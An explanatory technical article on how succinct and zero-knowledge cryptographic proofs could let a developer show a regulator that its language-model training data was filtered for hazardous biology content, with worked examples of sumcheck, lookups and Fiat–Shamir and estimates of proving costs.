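# Succinct proofs and zero knowledge in verifying that training data was filtered

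## The filtering claim and the two properties a proof can have

Developers train large language models on text gathered mostly from the web. Some first remove documents on dangerous subjects, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, which should limit what the model learns about them. A developer that filters its data this way will usually want to tell a regulator, a customer, or perhaps another government. The claim is hard for outsiders to check because the text is enormous and commercially secret, and the filter ran on the developer's own machines.

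Cryptographers have worked on problems like this since the 1980s. Their proof systems let one party convince another that a computation gave a certain result. A proof can be succinct, meaning that it is short and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. It can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that the checker learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. A proof can have either property without the other, so a regulator that is allowed to inspect the data in confidence has to ask whether it needs both.

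### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, that lacked "biothreat proxy knowledge", dual-use biology that stands in for the knowledge a weapon-maker would need. Before filtering, their main corpus held about 410 million web documents, or roughly 500 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

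A simple program first checks every document against a blocklist of technical terms. To build the list, the team had a large language model extract terms from 15,231 papers on the subjects they wanted to remove, and ended up with 6,178 terms. If the program finds fewer than two of them in a document, the document goes into the retained corpus, the text left for training. This step cleared 91.58% of the documents using string lookups on ordinary processors. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but 42% to 56% of what it flagged was harmless, depending on the test set.

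The other 8.42% go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team trained to estimate the probability that a passage contains proxy knowledge. It reads a long document in chunks, and the pipeline drops the document if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the documents in the last, more science-heavy phase of training. With a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed 2.02%.

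For their headline models, they skipped the classifier on the main corpus and removed everything the blocklist flagged. The version that used both stages throughout suppressed the unwanted knowledge nearly as well and did slightly better on general knowledge. It is the more natural choice for a commercial developer that does not want to lose half its harmless biology data.

Filtering takes much less computing than training, though how much less depends on what one counts. O'Brien and colleagues put the filter at 0.83% of the arithmetic in a training run, most of it spent building the filter. Running the finished classifier took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, a quarter of one percent of the 3.14 × 10²² used for training. The gap is much narrower in hardware time. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, while training took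 around 15,600.

A slightly larger case makes a convenient running example. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 1 billion documents and 1 trillion tokens, and its keyword stage escalates 10% of the documents to a classifier with 400 million parameters, about the size of ModernBERT-Large. If the 100 million escalated documents are of average length, the classifier reads 100 billion tokens. A network needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the classifier stage costs

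2 × (4 × 10⁸) × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations,

close to what O'Brien and colleagues spent. The true figure would probably be higher, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms.

### What the developer is claiming

"We filtered out the hazardous data" bundles together three statements that need separate evidence:

1. Coverage: the filter ran on every document in the corpus.
2. Output: the retained corpus is exactly what the filter let through, with nothing added or swapped afterwards.
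3. Training: the developer trained the model on the retained corpus and on nothing else.

Complete logs of a billion filter decisions would support the coverage statement, but they would not show whether an engineer copied a folder of virology papers into the training directory the next morning. This is why the output statement is separate. A single proof can establish both statements by showing that the retained corpus matches what the filter's rules give for every document in the declared corpus. It then hardly matters when the program ran. But both statements concern only the declared corpus, so a developer could make them true and still train on a second, undeclared one.

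Only the training statement closes that gap, and it is by far the hardest to establish. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, describes the obvious way to cheat: a developer first trains on its own scraped data and then on the approved data. The proposed remedy is for the developer to save checkpoints of the model and a record of the data used between them, so that a checker can rerun stretches of training and compare the results. Rerunning every stretch amounts to training the model again. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named the general problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and looked for checks that need less computation. One of these checks uses the tendency of models to overfit briefly to examples they have just seen.

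More recent work uses tamper-evident records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an append-only chain of records that lets a verifier check whether the trainer used a given sample, to rule out undeclared updates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer fixes its dataset and weights in advance and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later request the result of any function of the fixed data, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. One such function could count the documents that the filter would reject.

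All three statements can be true of a useless filter. In the running example, the developer could raise the filter's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, let far more biology through, and still prove coverage, output and training. Even the careful filter in *Deep Ignorance* has limits that a proof of execution would not reveal. Its expert labels came almost entirely from scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on them would do worse on lecture transcripts or exam questions, so they added versions of the papers rewritten in those forms. On the harder multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge, their model with two-stage filtering throughout still scored 35%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing.

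The same limit applies to ordinary programs. SP1 is a tool that proves a computer program was executed correctly. Its documentation, Succinct's *Security Model*, warns that such a proof does not show whether the program does what its developer intended. To learn whether a filter works well, someone has to test it on labelled documents or test the model trained on the filtered data.

### Provers, verifiers and commitments

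In the standard vocabulary, the developer is the prover and whoever checks the claim is the verifier, which might be a regulator, a rival state or the public. "Auditor" here means a verifier who may get confidential access to the developer's data and systems. The statement is the exact claim, which both sides know. The witness is the data that makes the statement true. For the filter, this means the documents, the classifier's weights and every intermediate value in the calculation. ZKProof's *information theoretic proof systems* (2020), a tutorial on how such proofs are built, describes this as a fixed rule that determines whether a witness fits a statement.

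A proof system must be sound, meaning that if the statement is false, the verifier rejects the proof except with negligible probability, whatever the prover does. Most practical systems are sound only against a prover with realistic computing power. Cryptographers call these systems arguments. The distinction matters little to a regulator, but it explains the acronym SNARK, which stands for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Non-interactive means that the prover sends a single message and the verifier need not reply.

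A statement about a secret corpus must also specify which corpus it concerns. Developers usually do this with a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data that they hand over early. The fingerprint is binding if the developer cannot later produce different data to match it, and hiding if nobody can learn the data from it. ZKProof compares a commitment with both properties to a locked box. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a common construction called a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes each training example, together with notes on its source and licence, into a short string, then hashes those strings in pairs, and repeats this until a single root remains. To show that an example belongs to the committed set, the trainer reveals the hashes along one path to the root. For a billion documents, that path has 30 steps and its hashes take up about a kilobyte.

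Matching hashes can identify exact copies of a text, but not different wordings with the same meaning. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this as a key drawback of cryptographic approaches, since a trivial change in wording produces a completely different hash. A proof that a particular virology paper is absent from the retained corpus therefore does not rule out the presence of a lightly edited copy.

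A commitment can also fail if the prover makes it too late. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for certifying models and found that most either left unclear when the prover sees the audit data or trusted the prover's training data or model. A prover that sees the audit data first can forge training data or a model to suit it. The developer in the running example should hand over the fingerprint of its corpus before learning what the auditor plans to test.

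The filtering claim relies on a SNARK being an argument of knowledge, because proving that a suitable corpus exists would show almost nothing. Countless inputs share any 32-byte fingerprint, even though nobody can find two of them. So whatever the developer did, there is almost certainly some corpus that matches the original corpus's fingerprint and that the filter turns into one matching the retained corpus's fingerprint. With an argument of knowledge, a prover can realistically produce a convincing proof only if it has such a corpus. Since it cannot have two corpora with the same fingerprint, the corpus in the proof must be the one it committed to.

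### Succinctness and zero knowledge

The simplest proof is to hand over the witness. The developer gives the auditor a trillion tokens and the filter, and the auditor runs the filter again. This method is perfectly sound, and ZKProof uses it as the baseline for judging efficiency. A succinct proof is much shorter than the witness, and verifying it usually also takes much less work than the original computation. *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, published by a16z crypto, the blockchain arm of a venture capital firm, notes that some systems have small proofs whose checking time still grows in step with the computation. A regulator checking a filter wants both short proofs and fast verification, so "succinct" means both from here on.

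A proof is zero knowledge if someone who knows only the statement could produce a convincing imitation of everything the verifier sees. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the witness beyond what the statement reveals. Because the verifier sees the statement, a developer that wants to keep secret how many documents the filter removed has to leave that number out of it.

The first general zero-knowledge proof, which ZKProof describes in detail, was not succinct. The prover wants to show that it can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, it shuffles the colours at random, puts the colour of each point in its own locked box, and lets the verifier pick any line. The prover opens the boxes at the two ends, and the verifier sees two different random colours, which it could have generated itself. If no valid colouring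 exists, at least one line will fail this check, so with *E* lines a single round catches a cheating prover with a probability of at least 1/*E*. After *k* × *E* rounds, the chance that the prover escapes detection has fallen to about e⁻ᵏ. But each round needs a new box for every point, so the full exchange is far longer than the list of colours it protects.

Later protocols need far less communication, but in many of them it still grows in proportion to the computation. According to Weng (2024), a naive implementation of a calculation made of *B* copies of a circuit of size *C* needs communication proportional to *B* × *C*, the size of the whole calculation. Weng presents a protocol that reduces this to *C*. Long proofs can still be useful, and *Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used a protocol of this family to prove facts about neural networks with more than 100 layers.

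A SNARK with zero knowledge, or zkSNARK, has both properties. One example is zkLLM, which proves that a language model computed its output correctly. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) reports that zkLLM produces a proof of under 200 kilobytes in less than 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A SNARK without the random masking that hides the witness is succinct but not zero-knowledge.

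| | Not succinct | Succinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Not zero-knowledge** | Plain re-execution: the auditor receives the corpus and runs the filter again | An unblinded SNARK: a short proof that may leak parts of the witness |
| **Zero-knowledge** | A proof as long as the computation, or longer, such as the three-colour protocol | A zkSNARK, such as zkLLM |

A product's name doesn't show which row it belongs in, because in the blockchain industry, where most of this software comes from, "zk" often means only "succinct". The a16z crypto article suggests that the habit may have begun with Zcash, a digital currency that was the first large deployment of SNARKs and did use zero knowledge. The label then spread to "ZK-rollups", services that process batches of transactions elsewhere and post a short proof to the main blockchain, typically without hiding anything. *Unmasking the Illusion* (Torralba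 Agell, 2024) calls their supposed privacy a common misconception and proposes names such as "Succinct Rollup".

The same goes for "zkVMs", which prove the execution of ordinary programs and so are the most likely starting point for proving a filter. According to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, most of them are not zero-knowledge unless the user adds a resource-intensive step, and the firm's own zkVM, Jolt, became zero-knowledge only with the update the post announces. Succinct describes the goal of SP1 as "a sound zero-knowledge proof", but says later on the same page that SP1's individual proofs do not currently have that property, though the optional compressed versions use methods that do. In *SNARKs for Virtual Machines are Non-Malleable*, Campanelli, Faonio and Russo use "zk" only for zero knowledge, and note in a footnote that this departs from common usage.

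A developer that trusts the label "zero-knowledge" could publish a proof that leaks parts of its training data. The same label could mislead a regulator into believing that fast verification requires it to agree never to see the data.

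## How a succinct proof spares the verifier the work, and what it costs the prover

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Matrix multiplication is the standard example, and it makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network such as the filter's classifier.

Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Repeating the work in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test. The verifier picks a column of *n* random numbers, *r*, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, the two final columns agree, because *A*(*Br*) = (*AB*)*r*. Each of the three products takes *n*² multiplications, so the test takes 3*n*² in total. For *n* = 4,096, repeating the work takes about 1,365 times as many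 multiplications as the test (*n*³/3*n*² = *n*/3).

If *C* is wrong, the matrix *AB* − *C* has a row with a nonzero entry, and the test misses the error only if that row multiplied by *r* is zero. Once the verifier has drawn every number in *r* except the one that multiplies the nonzero entry, only one value of the remaining number makes the product zero. So if the verifier draws each number from *p* possible values, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. Proof systems usually work with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, which keeps every number to a fixed size. With a prime near 2³¹, this bound is about one in two billion, and *k* independent tests reduce it to 1/*pᵏ*.

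Freivalds' test saves arithmetic, but the verifier still has to read all three matrices. In the running example, the classifier reads 100 billion tokens. Suppose one of its layers represents each token as 1,024 numbers and multiplies them by a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix. The inputs and outputs of that multiplication total about 200 trillion numbers. The test would cut the auditor's arithmetic about 500-fold, but the developer would still have to send all those numbers, and more for the next layer.

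### Sumcheck on four numbers

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, removes most of this reading. It proves the total of a long list of numbers to a verifier who never adds them up. Take the four numbers 0, 2, 1 and 6, and label them with the pairs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₂

takes those four values at those four points. It also has values everywhere else, and the protocol relies on them. The prover claims that the four numbers add up to 9.

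1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up over both values of x₂, and sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 1.
2. The verifier checks this message against the claim. It equals 1 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1, and 1 + 8 = 9. The verifier then picks a random challenge, say 5, and computes 7 × 5 + 1 = 36. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. The prover sends g(5, X) = 16X + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 26 = 36, picks another challenge, say 7, and computes 16 × 7 + 10 = 122.
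4. The verifier works out g(5, 7) directly. It is 10 + 105 + 7 = 122, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover falsely claims a total of 10, the honest message 7X + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 8X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover is left with another false claim to defend. With the challenge 5, it must defend 41 when the true value is 36. It can send 21X + 10 in the second round, but then the challenge 7 gives 157, while g(5, 7) is 122.

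Solberg (2026) shows in *Sable* that, with *n* variables each raised to at most the power *d*, a false claim survives with probability at most *nd*/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the verifier draws its challenges from. Sable is a system for proving what a language model computed. It does most of its arithmetic modulo a 31-bit prime, which is fast, but draws the challenges from a larger set of about 2¹²⁴ values to keep this probability small over many rounds.

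The protocol saves the verifier no work on a list of four numbers, but a list of 2ⁿ numbers takes only *n* rounds. The 100 trillion inputs to the classifier layer above would take 47 rounds, and doubling the corpus would add one more.

Sumcheck also suits matrix products, because every entry of *C* is a sum of products. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the prover and verifier treat each matrix as a polynomial, as with the four numbers, and the verifier picks a random point for *C*. The value there is a sum of 4,096 terms, each an *A* value times a *B* value, so 12 rounds are enough. Each message is a quadratic, which the prover can send as three numbers. At the end, the verifier needs just one value of *A* and one of *B*. Once the prover has multiplied the matrices, proving the result takes extra work proportional to their size, *n*², rather than *n*³. The large overheads of today's provers therefore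 come mostly from other work.

### Chaining the checks through a network

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how to link such checks through a whole computation, a method known by their initials, GKR. The prover starts from the output and works backwards. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. At each layer, the prover begins with a claim about the layer's output at one random point. A run of sumcheck turns it into a claim about the layer's input at a new random point, together with a claim about the layer's weights. That input is the output of the layer below, so the next run starts from the claim about it. The verifier checks each run and makes sure that the claims link up, without ever seeing the full set of intermediate values.

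For a filter, the output would be the list of decisions to keep or remove each document, and the input would be the documents' tokens. After a few dozen layers, a claim about billions of decisions becomes a handful of claims, each about one value of the corpus or the weights.

Sumcheck works well for addition and multiplication, but a neural network also uses functions such as exponentials and square roots, which take many of those operations to build. Provers handle these functions by lookup. The prover and verifier agree on a table of correct input–output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in its computation appears in the table.

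A popular way to show this, LogUp, turns the question into one about fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the computation used 4, 4 and 9. The prover commits to the number of times it used each table entry, here 0, 2 and 1. The verifier then wants to know whether

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

and tests the equation at a random value of Z. If the prover had used 5, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts could produce that term on the right. For a pair, the verifier picks a random multiplier β and treats the input plus β times the output as a single number.

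The filter's keyword stage could use lookups too, since it checks whether a word is on a list of 6,178 terms. To prove that a word is not on the list, the prover can show two terms that are next to each other in the alphabetized list, one that comes before the word and one that comes after it.

LogUp can accept a false value when there are at least *p* lookups, where *p* is the prime modulus. Modulo *p*, *p* copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so a prover can hide a false value by repeating it exactly *p* times. Solberg had to deal with this in Sable, because processing 4,096 tokens with a model of 32 billion parameters takes 108 billion lookups, about 50 times *p*. Sable therefore splits the lookups into 103 batches, each with fewer than *p* lookups.

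### Why the verifier need not read the corpus

At the bottom of the chain, the verifier still needs the value of the corpus polynomial at one random point. In the original GKR method, the verifier computes that value itself, so it has to read the whole input. A commitment to the corpus makes this unnecessary. The developer commits before learning the random point, then "opens" the commitment there by stating the value and proving that it matches the commitment.

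An opening can work as follows, using the four numbers from the sumcheck example. To find the value at (5, 7), the prover first uses the challenge 5 to merge each neighbouring pair (*a*, *b*) into (1 − 5)*a* + 5*b*. The pair (0, 2) becomes 10 and the pair (1, 6) becomes 26. The prover then uses the challenge 7 to merge 10 and 26 into (1 − 7) × 10 + 7 × 26 = 122. Each round of merging halves the table, until only the required value remains. The prover commits to each shorter table, and the verifier checks at a few random places that the prover merged correctly.

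Spot checks alone would miss a single altered entry, so the prover encodes the table with an error-correcting code before committing to it. In Sable, the encoded table is twice as long as the original, and changing one original number changes more than half of the encoded ones. About 150 random checks are then enough to detect a false table.

If the developer has already given the auditor a different fingerprint, such as the ordinary Merkle root described earlier, the proof must also show that both fingerprints belong to the same text, which requires proving the hashing too. For the hash function BLAKE3, Solberg measured a proving time of 1.3 to 2.4 microseconds per 64-byte block on one graphics processor (GPU), excluding a final opening step. A trillion tokens at about four bytes each fill some 63 billion blocks, so proving the hashing for the whole corpus would take one GPU one to two days,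 plus the time for that final step.

None of this hides the corpus completely, because messages such as 7X + 1 depend on the secret numbers and reveal a little about them. A zero-knowledge version has to mask these messages.

### Live challenges and the Fiat–Shamir method

In the example, the verifier picked 5 and 7 only after seeing the prover's messages. This order is essential because a prover that knew the challenge 5 in advance could claim a false total of 10 and send a line that passes the first check but still gives 36 at X = 5. It could then answer honestly for the rest of the proof.

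An auditor can supply the challenges live. The developer then gets one attempt at each, and the auditor sees any failure. But nobody else can rely on the record of the exchange, because an auditor who had agreed on the challenges with the developer beforehand could have produced the same record for a false claim. Live exchange is also slow when there are many rounds. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 challenges, which would take about seven hours to exchange one at a time at 50 milliseconds each.

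Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published the usual alternative in 1986. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. It cannot predict the hash, so it cannot choose a message to suit the challenge that follows. Anyone can recompute the hashes later, so the proof is a single file that a regulator, a court or a foreign government can each check.

However, a dishonest prover can now retry in private, making a small change to a message and computing the new challenge until it gets one that suits it. If a live prover could cheat with probability ε in any one round, a prover that computes *Q* hashes can succeed with probability up to about *Q* × ε. Solberg puts ε at 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, partly because a puzzle slows each attempt. Even after 2⁶⁰ hashes, a dishonest prover would have at most about a one in nine trillion chance of success.

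Private retries matter much more for a system that checks only samples. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves randomly chosen pieces of a language model's computation. Its default settings are meant to catch a provider only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are bad, so each sample misses the problem with probability at most one half. When the prover derives the selection by hashing, the system takes 315 samples in three groups of 105. A provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts then escapes detection with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

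If a client or auditor supplies the random seed after the provider has fixed its record, the system takes 153 samples, 162 fewer than it otherwise would. Each sample halves the chance of a miss in its group, so allowing for only 2³⁰ attempts removes 102 samples, and accepting a weaker guarantee, an error of 2⁻²⁰, removes the other 60. Song also cites a more fragile design by Lim and Yong, which samples only three internal blocks of a model. Without an outside source of randomness, a cheat could find a favourable selection of blocks in 12.5 milliseconds.

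All these error bounds apply only to the claim as encoded in the circuit, the list of equations that the prover's numbers must satisfy. If the equations are too loose, a prover can satisfy them with a computation other than the intended one and produce a valid proof. It is easy to write equations that are too loose when using arithmetic with remainders. Modulo 101, the numbers 3 and 104 are the same, so a document with a hazard score of 104 could pass as a 3 unless the circuit also limits how large a score can be. Solberg attached such limits to every equation and then tried to forge proofs. The verifier rejected the forgeries, but with slightly looser limits it would have accepted two of them.

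The Fiat–Shamir step can also fail. If the software leaves a message out of the hash, the prover can choose that message after seeing the challenge, so the step no longer protects against cheating.

Mathematical proof can remove some of this risk. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced a reply. The team proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics (see the section on trust through formal verification in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026), so someone still has to compare them by hand.

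### What proving costs today

FlashProve is also a good guide to the computing resources that proofs currently require. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. According to Pogorelec, the prover processes about 110 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100. That is about 72 times the GPU time per token of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The model's developer also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but a single commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

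By default, each FlashProve proof checks one output token, the one the model ranks highest given the input text. This would be a serious restriction for a chatbot, but it matters less for a filter, whose classifier processes a passage once and produces one score.

Solberg reports an overhead of a similar order for Sable, which does not hide its data. Proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as Solberg's own software takes to run the model and about 90 times as long as a faster serving program takes. The overhead ratio depends heavily on which software is the baseline. For another model, Sable's ratio is only 17, largely because Solberg's software runs that model slowly.

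Checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, while running the model again takes under two seconds on a GPU. At this size, the proof helps a verifier that lacks the weights or the hardware, but it doesn't save time for one that has both. It starts to save time on larger computations, because the checking time grows much more slowly than the computation. Going from 4,096 tokens to a single text of 16,384 increases the data in the proof 5.4 times but only doubles the checking time.

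Training takes much more computation to prove, because the prover has to account for how every weight update was calculated as well as for the model's output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare several systems. One, VeriLoRA, proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, in which a developer leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. In their own tests, Xia and colleagues found that checking a VeriLoRA proof took 14% to 31% as long as making it, which is tens of seconds for a step that runs in a fraction of a second.

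To prove the training statement, a developer would have to prove many thousands of such steps and cover all the weights. The training run in *Deep Ignorance* took around 15,600 processor-hours. If the thousandfold ratio carried over, proving it would take more than 15 million. Older systems are also slow. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit, which proves training on a committed dataset, at 328 seconds per training step for an image network with only 3.5 million parameters.

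zkLLMPoT, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026, avoids the problem by proving how well a finished model predicts test text. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text. The proof covers a single pass through the network, so the work it takes does not depend on how long training took. For 512 tokens on an A100 with 40 GB, they estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the parts, on made-up inputs, so a complete run could take longer.

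| System | What it proves | Hardware | Proving time | Compared with the ordinary computation | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | One output token after 1,024 tokens of text, 400 billion parameters | One H100 | About 9 seconds per request, in batches | 72 to 94 times per GPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| Sable | A 4,096-token sequence, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 50 times Solberg's software, about 90 times a faster program | 19 seconds on one core |
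| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One A100 (80 GB) | 122 to 249 seconds | About 1,000 times | 14% to 31% of the proving time |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | One A100 (40 GB) | 41 to 131 seconds | Not given | Under half a second |

A zkLLMPoT certificate gives direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about its training data. An auditor could choose passages on virology and test how well the model predicts them, since unusually good predictions can mean that the model memorised the text. But a model may predict a passage well because it was trained on something similar, or badly even though the passage was in its training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites work showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out training on a particular record.

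### Where the cost comes from

Xia and colleagues attribute much of the prover's overhead to its arithmetic. AI hardware gets most of its speed from circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Many provers work with numbers of about 256 bits, and each multiplication takes many smaller ones. Newer systems, including FlashProve and Sable, use 31-bit or 64-bit primes. By Solberg's figures, zkLLM, the 2024 system described earlier, takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, although Sable's faster GPU explains some of the difference and zkLLM also hides the weights.

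A proof also needs exact whole numbers, while ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals whose last digits can change with the hardware or the batch size. Solberg therefore replaced the model with a whole-number version and proved that version's computation. The top-ranked next token differs between the two versions at 13.7% of positions, though the whole-number version scores only 1.4 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Such differences could affect a filter with a threshold as low as 0.0105, because small changes in the score would move some documents across it. The developer would have to filter with the whole-number classifier, or the proof would not match the retained corpus.

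The witness also takes a lot of memory. In Sable it comes to about 20 million numbers per token. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single VeriLoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The step fits on one 80 GB card only because the software handles one layer at a time and reuses the memory. With 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, the step no longer fits on a 40 GB card.

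The prover must then commit to all this data and open the commitments. Xia and colleagues measured how each step's share of the proving time changes with the length of the text. For VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-parameter model, openings take 47% of the time at 64 tokens and 26% at 2,048. Opening the fixed weights takes about 11.5 seconds at either length, while the time to open the intermediate values grows from 6 seconds to 55. Lookups take another 27% to 39% of the proving time. In zkLLM, opening takes the largest share at 1,024 tokens, but at 2,048 computing the witness takes more, at 44%. No single step dominates in every system, so speeding up one operation usually speeds up the whole proof by less than that operation's own benchmark suggests.

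Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in running a network but little of the time spent proving the computation. In zkLLMPoT, the products with the weight matrices take 4 to 6 seconds of the total proving time of 41 to 59 seconds. Softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into proportions, takes the largest share, 56% to 64%.

### An estimate for the running example

The proving work that comes with the weights hardly matters for a filter, which applies the same small classifier to an enormous amount of text, so the proving time depends mainly on the work per token. For its 32-billion-parameter model, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. At that rate, the classifier in the running example, which has 400 million parameters and reads 100 billion tokens, would take 5,300 to 8,300 GPU-hours to prove.

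This is probably too low, because a small network has more intermediate values per parameter than a large one. For a model that uses 3.3 billion parameters per token, Sable takes 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds per parameter, so the filter would take 37,000 to 70,000 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Solberg assumes, the whole range runs from about $13,000 to $175,000. The keyword stage should add little. Sable proves about a billion lookups per second along with everything else, so a hundred lookups for each of the trillion tokens would take roughly a day on one GPU.

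Parameters and tokens give a more reliable estimate of the processor time needed for a proof than multiplying the filter's own processor time by FlashProve's overhead, because the work of proving depends on the computation, however efficiently the developer first ran it. The two methods give very different answers. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance*, which did about as much arithmetic as this filter, took 2,900 processor-hours, and multiplying that by FlashProve's overhead of 72 gives more than 200,000 processor-hours. But that run averaged only about 7 trillion operations per second on each processor, compared with about 560 trillion during training.

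The auditor's work also grows with the amount of text. If the developer made a separate FlashProve-sized proof for every 1,024 tokens, the classifier stage would need 98 million proofs. They would fill 1.8 petabytes, thousands of times the size of the text, and checking them one after another would take more than 50 years. A smaller model should need smaller proofs, but each would have to be several thousand times smaller just to match the size of the text. Putting more text into each proof helps, but memory soon limits how much can fit. Sable can prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 2.7 times the time it takes to prove one, but with eight it runs out of memory on a 96 GB card.

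The standard remedy is recursion, in which the prover makes a second proof that a verifier would accept the first. The prover can merge many proofs this way until a single short one remains. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports final proofs of 4 to 6 MB that take under 200 milliseconds to check, after merging proofs of individual fine-tuning steps that took 17 to 31 seconds each. Solberg estimates that the first layer would add about 10% to Sable's proving time, but has so far built only the part that handles hashing. For a corpus-sized filter, how much work the auditor saves depends on this merging, because unmerged proofs are short only compared with the model's arithmetic.

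## How zero knowledge is added, and what leaving it out saves

FlashProve hides the model's weights from the verifier and Sable does not, yet proving with either takes tens of times as long as running the model. FlashProve's proofs are also 6 to 27 times smaller than Sable's, according to Solberg, although they cover shorter texts. This suggests that most of a proof's overhead has little to do with secrecy.

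### The simulator

The formal definition of zero knowledge gives the job of imitating a proof without the witness to an imaginary program called a simulator. *zkComposer* (2026), which describes a prover for machine-learning models, makes this precise. Take any efficient test that reads a proof and answers 0 or 1. If π is a real proof and π′ is the simulator's output, the difference

|Pr[test(π) = 1] − Pr[test(π′) = 1]|

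must be negligible. Anything a verifier could extract from the real proof, it could then extract from the imitation too, so the proof adds nothing to what it could work out from the statement.

A real prover cannot use the simulator's method to forge proofs of false statements, because the method depends on restarting rounds, which a real prover cannot do once the verifier has chosen. In the three-colour protocol, the simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different colours in the boxes at the ends of that line, and fills the other boxes with anything. If the guess is wrong, it starts the round again.

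The definition of zero knowledge in *TeleSparse* (2025) requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, including dishonest ones. Many practical systems offer a weaker guarantee. Haböck and Kindi (2024), in *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs*, assume an honest verifier, which picks its challenges at random as the protocol prescribes. (STARKs are a popular family of proof systems that use hashing for their commitments.) With the Fiat–Shamir method, a hash function picks the challenges, so this assumption does no harm. The assumption matters when an auditor supplies challenges live, because the auditor could choose ones that expose more of the data.

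### What the verifier still learns

Zero knowledge hides only the witness. a16z crypto's *Jolt Alpha*, the manual for its zkVM, lists the program, its output and a flag showing whether it crashed as visible to the verifier even with zero knowledge switched on. Because the program is public, a developer that wants to keep its blocklist secret has to supply the list as a private input instead of writing it into the code. If a filter crashed on badly encoded text, the flag would reveal that the corpus contained some.

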